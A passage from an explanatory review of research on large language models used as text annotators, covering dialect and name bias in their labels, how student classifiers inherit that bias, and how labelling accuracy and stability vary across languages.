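Both cues reduced the number of tweets that workers thought could offend anyone. Only the race cue had a statistically significant effect on whether the workers themselves took offence.

One explanation is that knowing the dialect helped annotators interpret the words as the author meant them. Another, which Sap and colleagues raise themselves, is that it made annotators more careful about seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators described themselves as White, so the results might differ with other annotators. Sap and colleagues did not train new classifiers on the primed annotators' labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement in the labels a classifier would learn.

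### The same text in two dialects

Real tweets in different dialects also differ in topic and tone, which makes it hard to isolate an annotator's response to the dialect. Törnberg (2026) dealt with this in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* by writing 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Törnberg wrote each text in SAE, then made an AAE version with the same content by applying documented grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't".

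Nineteen LLMs from nine organisations, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and China's DeepSeek-V3, answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. The prompts did not mention dialect or race. Törnberg subtracted the share of "yes" answers for SAE from the share for AAE, so the gap of −0.774 for professional tone means "yes" was 77.4 percentage points less common for AAE.

| Question about the text or its writer | Average gap, AAE minus SAE | Models with a gap in this direction |
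|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Many people use "professional tone" to mean standard English, so an LLM that answers "no" for AAE may be applying the usual meaning of the term. Törnberg replies that AAE has its own consistent grammar and that there is no linguistic reason to penalise it. The smaller gaps on intelligence and toxicity are stronger evidence of bias, because nothing in the AAE version suggests that the writer is less intelligent or the message more harmful.

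The models also differed widely from one another. The gap on professional tone ranged from −0.145 to −0.988. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judged the tone professional in 94% of answers for SAE and none for AAE, and judged the writer likely to use drugs in 0.4% of answers for SAE and 27% for AAE. In a training set labelled by this model, AAE grammar would predict a label of unprofessional tone almost perfectly, and a student classifier readily learns a pattern that strong.

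Törnberg did not collect human answers to the same questions, so the gaps do not show whether LLMs are more biased than people. The sample is also small, at 35 pairs of texts. Each model labelled batches of texts 50 times per question, which gives a precise estimate of its behaviour on these pairs but is weaker evidence about other texts. The AAE versions may also use dialect features more densely than most people do. The dialects and names are specific to the United States.

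*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) also tested anger detection on real posts, using 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. Only African American annotators fluent in AAE labelled the tweets with the most AAE features, which avoided much of the gold-label problem. Judged against these labels, GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAE as in general American English. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate of 25% for general American English and 60% for AAE. Because the restriction on annotators applied only to the AAE tweets, some of the difference could come from who labelled each set.

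The problem may extend well beyond AAE. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2025) tested five LLMs on 60 varieties from ten language clusters and found that their toxicity judgements changed with dialect. The models' disagreement with human judgements was a more persistent problem than their inconsistency between dialects.

### Names have much smaller effects

Törnberg also tested the effect of names, using 211 short biographies. In a typical one, a person gives their first name and says they enjoy quiet moments at home and don't mind routine. Törnberg changed only the name, using names associated with White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people. The LLMs answered 39 questions, including whether the person was aggressive, intelligent or self-disciplined.

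Black names made models an average of 1.2 percentage points more likely to label a person aggressive and 6.0 points less likely to label them self-disciplined. Asian names made models 4.3 points more likely to label a person intelligent but 3.6 points less likely to label them confident. These changes fit familiar stereotypes, but they are much smaller than the dialect gaps. Only 116 of 2,964 tests were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

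Törnberg relies heavily on agreement between models. For example, 18 of 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, although the effect was significant in only one. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but the 19 results are not independent. The models labelled the same biographies and probably shared much of their training text, and several came from the same company.

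The usual direction of bias reversed for hireability. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points, and people with Black names as more hireable by an average of 3.1 points. In studies of human employers, applicants with minority names tend to receive fewer replies. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against name-based hiring discrimination, which outsiders can easily test, and have overcorrected. This is plausible, but the study did not compare the models before and after any such training.

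An audit of an LLM annotator that swapped names would show a slight preference for Black applicants, even though the same models rated AAE writers as hireable 30.5 points less often than SAE writers. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found a similar difference in hate-speech labels. Adding dialect features to a text changed the models' labels more often than adding a phrase that stated the speaker's identity. Larger models changed their labels less often in both cases.

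Small name effects are also less likely to affect a student classifier's decisions, because raising the chance of an "aggressive" label from 10% to 11% does not change which label is more likely. The extra percentage point would matter more to a researcher who uses the LLM's labels directly to compare groups.

Other research changes the identity assigned to the annotator. In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs label posts while acting as annotators with contrasting identities, such as Black and non-Black or Muslim and non-Muslim. Within each pair, 1.7% to 12.4% of the labels differed. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since Gilardi and colleagues found that 3% to 9% of ChatGPT's labels changed between identical runs. Das, Zhang and colleagues also did not vary the dialect of the posts.

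An LLM can be biased against a dialect without agreeing more with one group of annotators than another. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three LLMs with human annotators on four tasks and found no clear tendency for the LLMs to agree more with annotators of any particular gender, race or level of education. Any statistically significant differences were small. This result is compatible with Törnberg's. If AAE posts make up 5% of a dataset, an LLM could mislabel many of them and still agree about equally often with Black and White annotators overall.

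### From LLM labels to student classifiers

The direct evidence that student classifiers inherit dialect bias comes from Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used LLMs including GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven hate-speech datasets, trained classifiers on the LLM labels for each, and tested the classifiers on tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to negative classes, such as hate or abuse, more often than SAE tweets, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE.

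The false positive rate is the more important result. More abuse in the AAE tweets could explain why a classifier flagged more of them overall, but not why it flagged more of the harmless ones. Together with the evidence that LLMs judge AAE more harshly, this result makes it likely that classifiers learn the bias in their labels and apply it to new tweets.

It is harder to show that the LLM added bias of its own. An LLM-trained classifier that over-flags AAE might have done the same with human labels, as the classifiers in the 2019 studies did. The choice of tweets can also contribute, because researchers often build hate-speech datasets by searching for insulting words, which brings in many AAE tweets that use those words harmlessly. A classifier built on a pretrained language model may also have learned associations with AAE from its pretraining text.

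A researcher can separate these causes by training the same student twice on the same tweets, once with the original human labels and once with the LLM's. The tweets and the student would then contribute equally to both results, and any remaining difference would come from the labels. Suppose the two students had these false positive rates:

| Hypothetical student | AAE | SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
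| Trained on human labels | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Trained on LLM labels | 25% | 15% | 10 points |

With LLM labels, more harmless AAE tweets would be flagged, but the gap between dialects would shrink because SAE writers would also fare worse. Whether the LLM made the bias worse would depend on the measure. A study that reported only the second row would show that the classifier was biased, but not whether the LLM had made the bias worse.

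Hakimi and colleagues trained matched student models on human and GPT-5.2 labels for German comments about immigration, but they did not compare dialects. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied how models inherit gender and cultural bias from LLM-generated text, so its results do not isolate the effect of a wrong label on a real post.

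### Why telling an LLM the dialect can backfire

Okpala and Cheng also adapted priming to LLMs by including dialect information in the prompt. Priming had made human annotators less likely to flag AAE, but it made the LLMs more likely to give AAE tweets negative labels.

A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on how the texts are presented. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in SAE with the same intended meaning. Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) rated each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including rudeness, intelligence and articulation. They saw the two versions separately or side by side, with or without the name of the dialect.

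The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When rating tweets separately and without dialect names, all three models gave SAE higher scores for positive traits and AAE higher scores for negative ones. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69.

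Showing both versions together increased the gap for most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52%. Naming the dialects widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. But when tweets appeared separately, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B were less biased with the dialect name than without it. The paper's general claim that dialect labels worsen bias is therefore too broad, as it fits the side-by-side results better than the separate ones. Showing both versions together also had inconsistent effects in other Llama models.

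Kondapally and colleagues present their finding as contrary to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, LLMs in that study described African Americans positively when asked about them openly, but produced negative stereotypes when prompted about AAE speakers. The two results may be compatible, because a question that only names a group contains no AAE text. Adding a dialect name to an AAE tweet keeps the original wording, so the model responds to both the name and the dialect.

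Telling people and LLMs that a text is in African American English (AAE) may affect them differently partly because of what each already knows, though this explanation is speculative. A person who doesn't recognise AAE learns something from being told, and may reconsider whether a phrase is an insult. An LLM can often detect the dialect from the text alone, so naming it adds little information and may strengthen the associations the model already has. The instructions may matter as well, since Sap and colleagues named the dialect and also asked people to think about the author's race.

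Labelling projects often put several posts in one prompt to save money. Törnberg did this too, in batches of ten texts drawn at random from both dialects, so comparison within a batch may have enlarged the gaps in the results. This effect is probably weaker in ordinary projects, because two versions of the same post rarely appear together.

Storing probabilities instead of single answers would not remove the problem. Kondapally and colleagues found that a model could give the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same score but assign that score a higher probability for one dialect. A student model trained on the probabilities could learn this difference even when the labels matched. The researchers also tried to correct the labeller by training Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about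 half the traits but widened it for others. The results were less consistent when it rated them side by side.

### Some models flag too little

LLM annotators can also fail to label harmful text as harmful. Social-desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that seem acceptable instead of accurate ones. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, applied this idea to LLM labels. A model trained to avoid offensive output might label too few texts as hateful, or too many, since a permissive label could also seem unacceptable.

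Kotte tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on English tweets. With a plain instruction, they made these errors:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly called hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly called offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

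Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient and Mistral and Qwen2.5 as overcorrecting, but the table shows that the errors also depend on the task. When detecting hate speech, Mistral and Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the tweets that were not hateful. When detecting offensive language, they missed a larger share of harmful tweets than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. The three models differ in both their original training data and their later training, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the errors. Social desirability remains one possible explanation.

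Larger models can also disagree about how much to flag. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, which used the same two questions for both models, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of 25,974 comments as hostile to immigrants, while a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters labelled 30.6% of them as hostile. If a project changed its LLM halfway through, hostility could appear to rise only because the labelling had changed.

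Opposite errors can also cancel out in the totals. In Kotte's hate-speech test, the gold labels and Zephyr's labels each marked 43.0% of tweets as hateful. But out of every 1,000 tweets, Zephyr missed about 136 hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 136 others. Kotte did not break the errors down by dialect, but the same cancellation could hide dialect bias. If most of the missed tweets were in SAE and most of the wrongly flagged ones in AAE, the total would still look correct, but a student model trained on the labels would learn to miss hateful posts in SAE and flag harmless ones in AAE.

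## How well do language models label text in languages other than English?

Recent LLMs label political text about as accurately in many other languages as in English. Slightly older LLMs did no better than guessing in some low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data. Accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task, sometimes more than on the language.

Studies of this question measure accuracy, consistency, or stability. Accuracy is how well an LLM's labels match those of people who know the language. Consistency is whether the LLM gives the same label to translations of the same text. Stability is whether the label stays the same when researchers change a part of the prompt that should not matter.

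Only accuracy measures label quality directly. An LLM that called every post harmless would be perfectly consistent and stable but would miss all hate speech. Inconsistency still indicates errors, because if two faithful translations of a post get different labels, at least one label is wrong.

### From 88% accuracy in English to guessing in Amharic

The largest gap comes from *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025). The researchers collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. The comments were in English, Afaan Oromo, Amharic or Tigrigna, or mixed English with one of the other three. Annotators proficient in each language labelled them. The researchers tested LLMs on 1,000 comments from each group, half of them hateful. The prompts gave instructions in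 English and six worked examples in the language of the comments.

These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column follows from the published precision and recall.

| Comments | Accuracy | Hateful comments found | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| English mixed with an Ethiopian language | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| Afaan Oromo | 51% | 8% | 6% |
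| Amharic | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Tigrigna | 47% | 32% | 37% |

Half the comments were hateful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o did no better than that in Amharic, where it flagged hateful and harmless comments equally often. It did almost as badly on comments that mixed languages, even though these were partly in English.

The F1 scores in this study can be misleading. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the highest F1 for Amharic, at 67.3%, but it labeled all 500 hateful comments and 486 of the 500 harmless ones as hateful. Labeling every comment hateful would have scored 66.7%.

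This comparison is better controlled than most, because all the comments came from the same kind of video and the researchers used the same definition of hate speech for each language. But some results look odd. The rows for two other models contain identical numbers, in some cases for different languages, which suggests a copying mistake. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters labelled only 36.5% of the Tigrigna comments correctly. A model that did not understand Tigrigna would score about 50%, so either this one treated something more common in harmless comments as a sign of hate speech, or the data contain a fault. Such a fault could explain GPT-4o's results only if it affected all three Ethiopian languages.

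### No general advantage for English on political text

Results are very different for election manifestos. Coders at the Comparative Manifesto Project split manifestos into short statements and assign each one a code, such as "Environmental Protection" or "Welfare State Expansion". In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) asked LLMs to code 150,000 of these statements, drawn from 513 manifestos in 48 countries and 32 languages. The LLMs chose among 56 codes, which fall into seven broad domains such as the economy. Each prompt contained the list of codes, some decision rules and eight short examples, and the LLM labelled each statement in its original language.

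Four cheaper models assigned the right code to between 21% and 34% of the statements, compared with less than 2% for guessing. Four stronger models, tested on a subset of 30,000 statements, got 31% to 48% right.

Three of the four cheaper models were slightly more accurate on the other 31 languages combined than on English, by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral Small 4, was 3.0 points less accurate. The stronger models were not more accurate on English either, as this selection of languages shows.

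| Language | Statements | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8 Max | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,983 | 42.3% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 30.0% |
| Estonian | 228 | 57.5% | 60.5% | 52.2% | 34.6% |
| Georgian | 287 | 47.0% | 54.7% | 45.6% | 30.0% |
| Turkish | 752 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 31.4% |
| Hungarian | 806 | 46.2% | 52.1% | 42.4% | 26.8% |
| Korean | 314 | 46.5% | 55.1% | 39.8% | 24.5% |
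| Maltese | 214 | 39.7% | 44.9% | 42.1% | 29.4% |
| French | 1,525 | 39.9% | 44.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% |
| Greek | 892 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |

All four models did better on Estonian and Georgian than on French, even though far less text exists online in those two languages. The samples differ too much to show that LLMs understand Estonian better than English. The Estonian statements come from five manifestos in one country, while the English ones come from 75 manifestos in seven countries. Each language also has its own parties, coders and mix of topics. Every model was most accurate on statements about welfare and quality of life, so a language with many such statements would look easier.

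Greek had the lowest scores, but the models seem to have understood much of the text. Gemini, Qwen and Mistral Medium each found the right broad domain slightly more often in Greek than in English (62.6% versus 61.9% for Gemini), but they chose the wrong code within that domain much more often in Greek. The Greek statements may involve harder distinctions, the Greek coders may have applied the codes differently, or the models may have missed finer shades of meaning. The study cannot separate these explanations.

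Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, also found that LLMs performed well across languages. They used 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on state subsidies, given in ten languages. They had LLMs score each sentence from anti-subsidy to pro-subsidy, then averaged the scores for each speech. The best models' averages had a correlation above 0.90 with scores from crowd workers.

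This is an easier test than labelling individual texts, because scattered errors tend to cancel out when a researcher averages many sentences. Some systematic errors also leave the correlation unchanged, such as an LLM rating every speech ten points too favourable to subsidies. The crowd workers read official translations into six languages, so the study did not compare the LLMs with native speakers' judgements of the original speeches. Le Mens and Gallego found that some LLMs performed better in some languages than in others, and warned that such differences could distort comparisons between countries.

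Rathje and colleagues (2024) also found GPT models effective for psychological text analysis in 12 languages, according to Zaghouani (2026) in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*. Models that are effective overall could still be weak in one or two of those languages. But this result and the one on parliamentary speeches show that poor performance outside English is not inevitable, even for models from 2024 or earlier.

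### The task can matter more than the language

LLMs also make many mistakes in English, so when their labels differ from human labels in several languages, language is not necessarily the cause. *Universal NER*, a project in which volunteers mark the names of people, places and organisations in many languages, is a good example. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 30 datasets in 22 languages. They gave three LLMs the human annotators' guidelines, without tuning the prompts, and compared the LLM and human labels on 19 datasets.

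The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 0.497 against the main human annotator for each dataset. Pairs of human annotators averaged 0.741. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored lower than Claude.

The models also made labelling errors in English. In one English dataset, humans marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Many of the extras were probably general references to organisations instead of names. The models also overlooked details of the guidelines, such as the rule that countries and similar political entities count as organisations, not places. Both people and models had trouble with names that can be either, such as "the White House", which is an organisation when it announces a policy and a place when it hosts a meeting.

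Scores varied widely by language. Agreement between LLMs and humans was strong on the Greek dataset and low on the Czech one, but Greek was the worst language in the manifesto coding study. A model's performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another in the same language.

Language affected the kind of error, however. The English dataset belongs to a collection of the same 1,000 sentences translated into several languages. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini generally marked 30% to 90% more names in this collection than humans did. All three LLMs marked 30% to 60% fewer names than humans on the Korean version and on a separate set of Hebrew news. The English and Korean sentences have the same content, so a difference in topic cannot explain the change from too many names to too few. An average F1 score would not show this change, because both errors lower F1.

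The human figures are uncertain as well. For the Korean version, only about 12% of the documents were labelled by two people. They agreed closely on people's names (0.945) but poorly on organisations (0.443). Some of the LLMs' apparent errors are therefore probably cases where people disagree.

LLMs came much closer to human annotators in a study of spoken Mandarin, *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 64 stories that children and adults had told from a series of pictures. Human annotators and LLMs decided whether each story contained 17 elements, such as a dog's wish to catch a mouse. DeepSeek-R1 had a kappa of 0.794 with the human annotators, compared with 0.872 between the two humans.

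That is about nine tenths of the human figure, compared with about two thirds for Claude when marking names. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. The Mandarin task was also narrower, since everyone described the same few picture stories, and specialists had refined the prompt in pilot tests. Mandarin has an enormous amount of digital text, and all four LLMs came from Chinese developers, so the result is weak evidence of how an English-centric model would handle a low-resource language.

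Even in this study, DeepSeek-R1's kappa depended heavily on what it had to find. It was 0.966 for references to time but 0.63 for a character's attempt to do something, where the humans' agreement with each other was only 0.73. A small difference in wording can separate a goal ("wanted to eat") from an attempt ("was grabbing") or an outcome ("ate"). A smaller model that researchers could run on their own hardware had an overall kappa of 0.53.

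People as well as LLMs score low on the manifesto coding scheme. Li and Fang recalculated results from an earlier test in which coders labelled British and New Zealand manifesto excerpts. On average, the coders matched the official code for 47% of the British statements and 60% of the New Zealand ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 48% of its statements correctly, although these were different texts.

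Training on human labels helps with such specialised tasks. ManifestoBERTa, a much smaller classifier that the Manifesto Project trained on its own coded statements, correctly labelled 52% of statements in a set that excluded its training documents. GPT-5.4-nano correctly labelled 34% of the same statements.

The most common mistake, which all eight LLMs made, was to label statements against economic growth as "Environmental Protection". The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models mislabelled 60% to 64% of such statements this way, compared with 38% to 51% for the cheaper versions, even though the stronger models were more accurate overall. Environmental protection and opposition to growth often occur together, much as border vocabulary and hostility do in comments about immigration. Because models from four developers share the error, switching to another developer's LLM would not remove it.

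### Translations of the same content can get different labels

Comparing translations avoids some of the problems with comparing unrelated texts. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five LLMs as judges, which assessed answers instead of labelling ordinary texts. The datasets had matching content in several languages and covered reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, with 25 languages across the five tasks. The LLMs judged whether each answer was correct and, in a separate test, graded it from 1 to 5.

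The researchers treated an LLM's judgements in each language as a separate annotator's and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The paper's summary gives an average of about 0.3, but the scores in its results are lower, averaging 0.24 for the yes-or-no judgements and 0.17 for the grades.

These numbers understate how consistent the LLMs were. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so the right judgement was always "yes". That makes chance agreement very high, so a few disagreements are enough to produce a low kappa. The last column below shows roughly how often the judgements matched across languages for reading comprehension, estimated from the published accuracy and kappa.

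| Model | Answers judged correct | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 has a very low kappa even though its judgements matched about 96% of the time, whereas Llama 3.3 has a low kappa because about three in ten pairs of its judgements conflicted. The test included no wrong answers, so it could not show whether the LLMs would catch a mistake in any language.

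The evidence on low-resource languages is more worrying. In mathematics, one model's judgements in English and Telugu had a kappa of 0.002, almost exactly chance agreement. In reading comprehension, kappa between judgements in English and those in Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. High chance agreement distorts the reading results, but it is a smaller problem in mathematics because the LLMs accepted only 56% to 85% of the correct answers.

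Fu and Liu found no direct gain in consistency from larger models. Among versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, consistency did not rise steadily with size, and on translation the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. They also concluded that multilingual training did not help, because Aya Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model, showed no clear advantage. This second conclusion is weaker because Aya differs from the other models in size, developer and training data, and it was more consistent on average than the larger Llama 3.3 on the yes-or-no judgements. Isolating the effect would require comparing two versions of one model, with and without the multilingual training.

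As a remedy, the researchers took a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote did better than the least consistent of the three models in eight of ten tests, but better than the most consistent in only two. Voting offers some protection for a project that doesn't know which model is least reliable, but choosing the best single model usually worked better.

### The same text can get a different label under a different prompt

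Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, studied the stability of LLM labels on 5,000 Bangla (Bengali) comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students chose among six labels, including "violence", "propaganda" and "not hateful", and the majority choice became the gold label. Seventeen LLMs labelled the same comments zero-shot. One prompt told each LLM to act as an annotator with a particular identity, such as a woman, a Muslim or a journalist, and a second prompt gave it the opposite identity.

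Between 0.64% and 31.45% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the identity. The highest figure came from GPT-3.5 Turbo with the identities "journalist" and "not journalist". The table shows how often changing "female" to "not female" altered the label, and how well the labels under the "female" prompt agreed with human labels.

| Model | Labels that changed | Kappa with human labels |
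|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.9% | 0.69 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.9% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8% | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 0.24 |

Llama 3.2 was the most stable model in this comparison but also one of the least accurate, with agreement barely above chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its labels far more often but agreed much more closely with the human annotators. A project that chose an LLM for its stability could easily end up with less accurate labels.

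Hasan and colleagues treat any change in the label as bias. That may be too strict, since an LLM could take "act as a female annotator" as a request for a woman's point of view, and people with different identities sometimes disagree about hate speech. Small changes may also come from ordinary variation between identical runs.

The study has no matching English test, so it cannot show that the instability comes from Bangla. About six in seven of the Bangla figures are no higher than 12.4%, the maximum that Das, Zhang and colleagues found for English posts. The two studies used different models and identities, but the comparison gives little reason to think LLMs respond more strongly to an annotator's identity in Bangla than in English.

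In another test, which used only the gender identities, Hasan and colleagues wrote the instruction at four levels of detail: a single sentence, several sentences with a stated goal, a list of instructions, and instructions with worked examples. They report that more than 26% of labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite changed with the annotator's gender. Yet their main results give Mixtral a rate of only 0.8% for the same pair of identities. Either the wording made a very large difference or the figures conflict. The paper has other discrepancies, such as a kappa for GPT-4o Mini of 0.42 in the text and 0.60 in the results for the same identity. The broad finding that some models are much less stable than others is more reliable than the exact numbers.

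Newer models can also label text inconsistently, even when their average accuracy hardly changes. Li and Fang raised the randomness setting in three of their cheaper LLMs, and between 24% and 36% of the manifesto codes changed, while accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. When they reversed the order of the codes within each domain in GPT-5.4-nano's prompt, 24% of its labels changed and accuracy shifted by 0.3 points. With 56 codes, some of them very similar, many statements probably fit two or more codes almost equally well. Two research groups could use the same LLM, report the same accuracy and still label one statement in four differently.

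### Why comparisons with English are difficult

Researchers who compare languages have to choose between original texts and translations. Original texts show how people write, but they differ in topic and style. Translations keep the content the same but can carry over assumptions from the source language. Zaghouani recommends original texts that serve a similar purpose in each society, even if they do not express the same ideas. This seems the better choice for hate speech, because a translated English insult may be one that no Amharic speaker would use. However, with original texts, researchers cannot be sure whether a lower score comes from the language or from harder texts.

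Errors in the gold labels can also create a gap in measured accuracy between languages that has nothing to do with the LLM. Suppose an LLM labels English and Tamil posts perfectly, but human annotators mislabelled 5% of the English posts and 20% of the Tamil ones. The LLM would appear to be 95% accurate in English and 80% accurate in Tamil. Publishing the agreement between human annotators in each language helps readers judge the quality of the gold labels, although annotators who share a misunderstanding can agree on the wrong label.

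Accuracy also depends on how common each label is in the test set. An LLM that misses most hate speech can score 90% in a language where only 5% of the test posts are hateful, but it will score much lower where half of them are. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments in every language. Most of these studies used English prompts, which may have affected the results.

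Much of the evidence also predates current models. The Ethiopian, Bangla and translation-based studies all used LLMs from 2025 or earlier, including several that were already old when the papers appeared. The manifesto study tested the most recent models and shows clear progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's.

However, newer models do not always narrow the gap between languages. From the older Gemini model to the newer one, accuracy rose by 15 points in English but only 10 in Greek. Between the two GPT models, the gap between English and Greek stayed at about 15 points. The study's 32 languages include none native to Africa or South Asia, so its encouraging results do not show whether the problems in Amharic or Telugu persist in newer models.

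### Many checks leave out the languages that need them most

Researchers can check how well an LLM labels text in a given language by comparing a sample of its labels with those of competent speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys how often they do this when they use LLMs to judge the output of other systems. A search of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research, found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, of which only 33 used them in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages.

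Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the LLM judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check it directly. The 23 papers did not necessarily check every language they covered. One of them presented a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese dialogues but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a direct check judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali, Yoruba and Telugu.

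Fifteen of the papers also used only one family of models, which was GPT in ten of them. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The survey excludes studies in which an LLM labels text for training or analysis, so its figures do not show how often people check synthetic training labels. In both cases, projects turn to LLMs partly because competent annotators are scarce or expensive, which also makes it hard to test the LLM.

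Testing only in English can miss a model's failures in other languages, though it is cheaper. Zaghouani describes research by Naous and Xu in which language models handled Western cultural references better than Arab ones, and the difference was smaller in English than in Arabic. In the Ethiopian study, a researcher who tested GPT-4o only on the English comments would have measured 88% accuracy and not learned that its Amharic labels were guesses.

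## Does the language gap reach the datasets and classifiers built from these labels?

The language gap did reach the classifier in the closest test so far. A classifier trained on GPT-4's labels did almost as well as one trained on human labels for German forum posts, but far worse for Spanish ones. Small classifiers can beat the LLM that produced their training data, especially in low-resource languages, but in those languages they fall further behind classifiers trained on human data. Developers have used one LLM's judgements of English web pages to build filters that select training text in more than 100 languages.

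### What a direct test needs

A direct test would repeat the matched comparison described for dialects across several languages. For each language, researchers would train one student model on native speakers' labels and another on an LLM's labels for the same texts, then score both on new texts labelled by native speakers.

Researchers should compare how much accuracy the student model loses in each language when it is trained on the LLM's labels instead of human ones. A student may do worse in Tamil than in English even with perfect labels, because the pretrained model it builds on is weaker in Tamil, and comparing losses removes that difference. Researchers also need to check which texts each student gets wrong, since a student can lose accuracy without reproducing the LLM's mistakes.

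Hakimi and colleagues trained matched students in this way, but only on German comments. A study of crime forums did the same in two languages. The other multilingual studies had the LLM write the training texts as well as label them, so they test a related practice.

### Crime forums in Spanish and German

Labelling posts from underground forums, where people discuss hacking, fraud and other crimes, requires annotators who know both the language and the subject, and such people are scarce. *Lost in Translation: Analyzing Non-English Cybercrime Forums* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an LLM could replace them. Two people independently labelled each of 1,638 Spanish and 1,773 German posts with a type of crime or "none", and a third labelled the posts they disagreed on. GPT-4 received the same instructions and an example of each type.

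The student model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It used the words in each post and was not pretrained on either language. The table gives F1 scores against the human labels.

| | Spanish | German | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on human labels | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4's own labels | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Student trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

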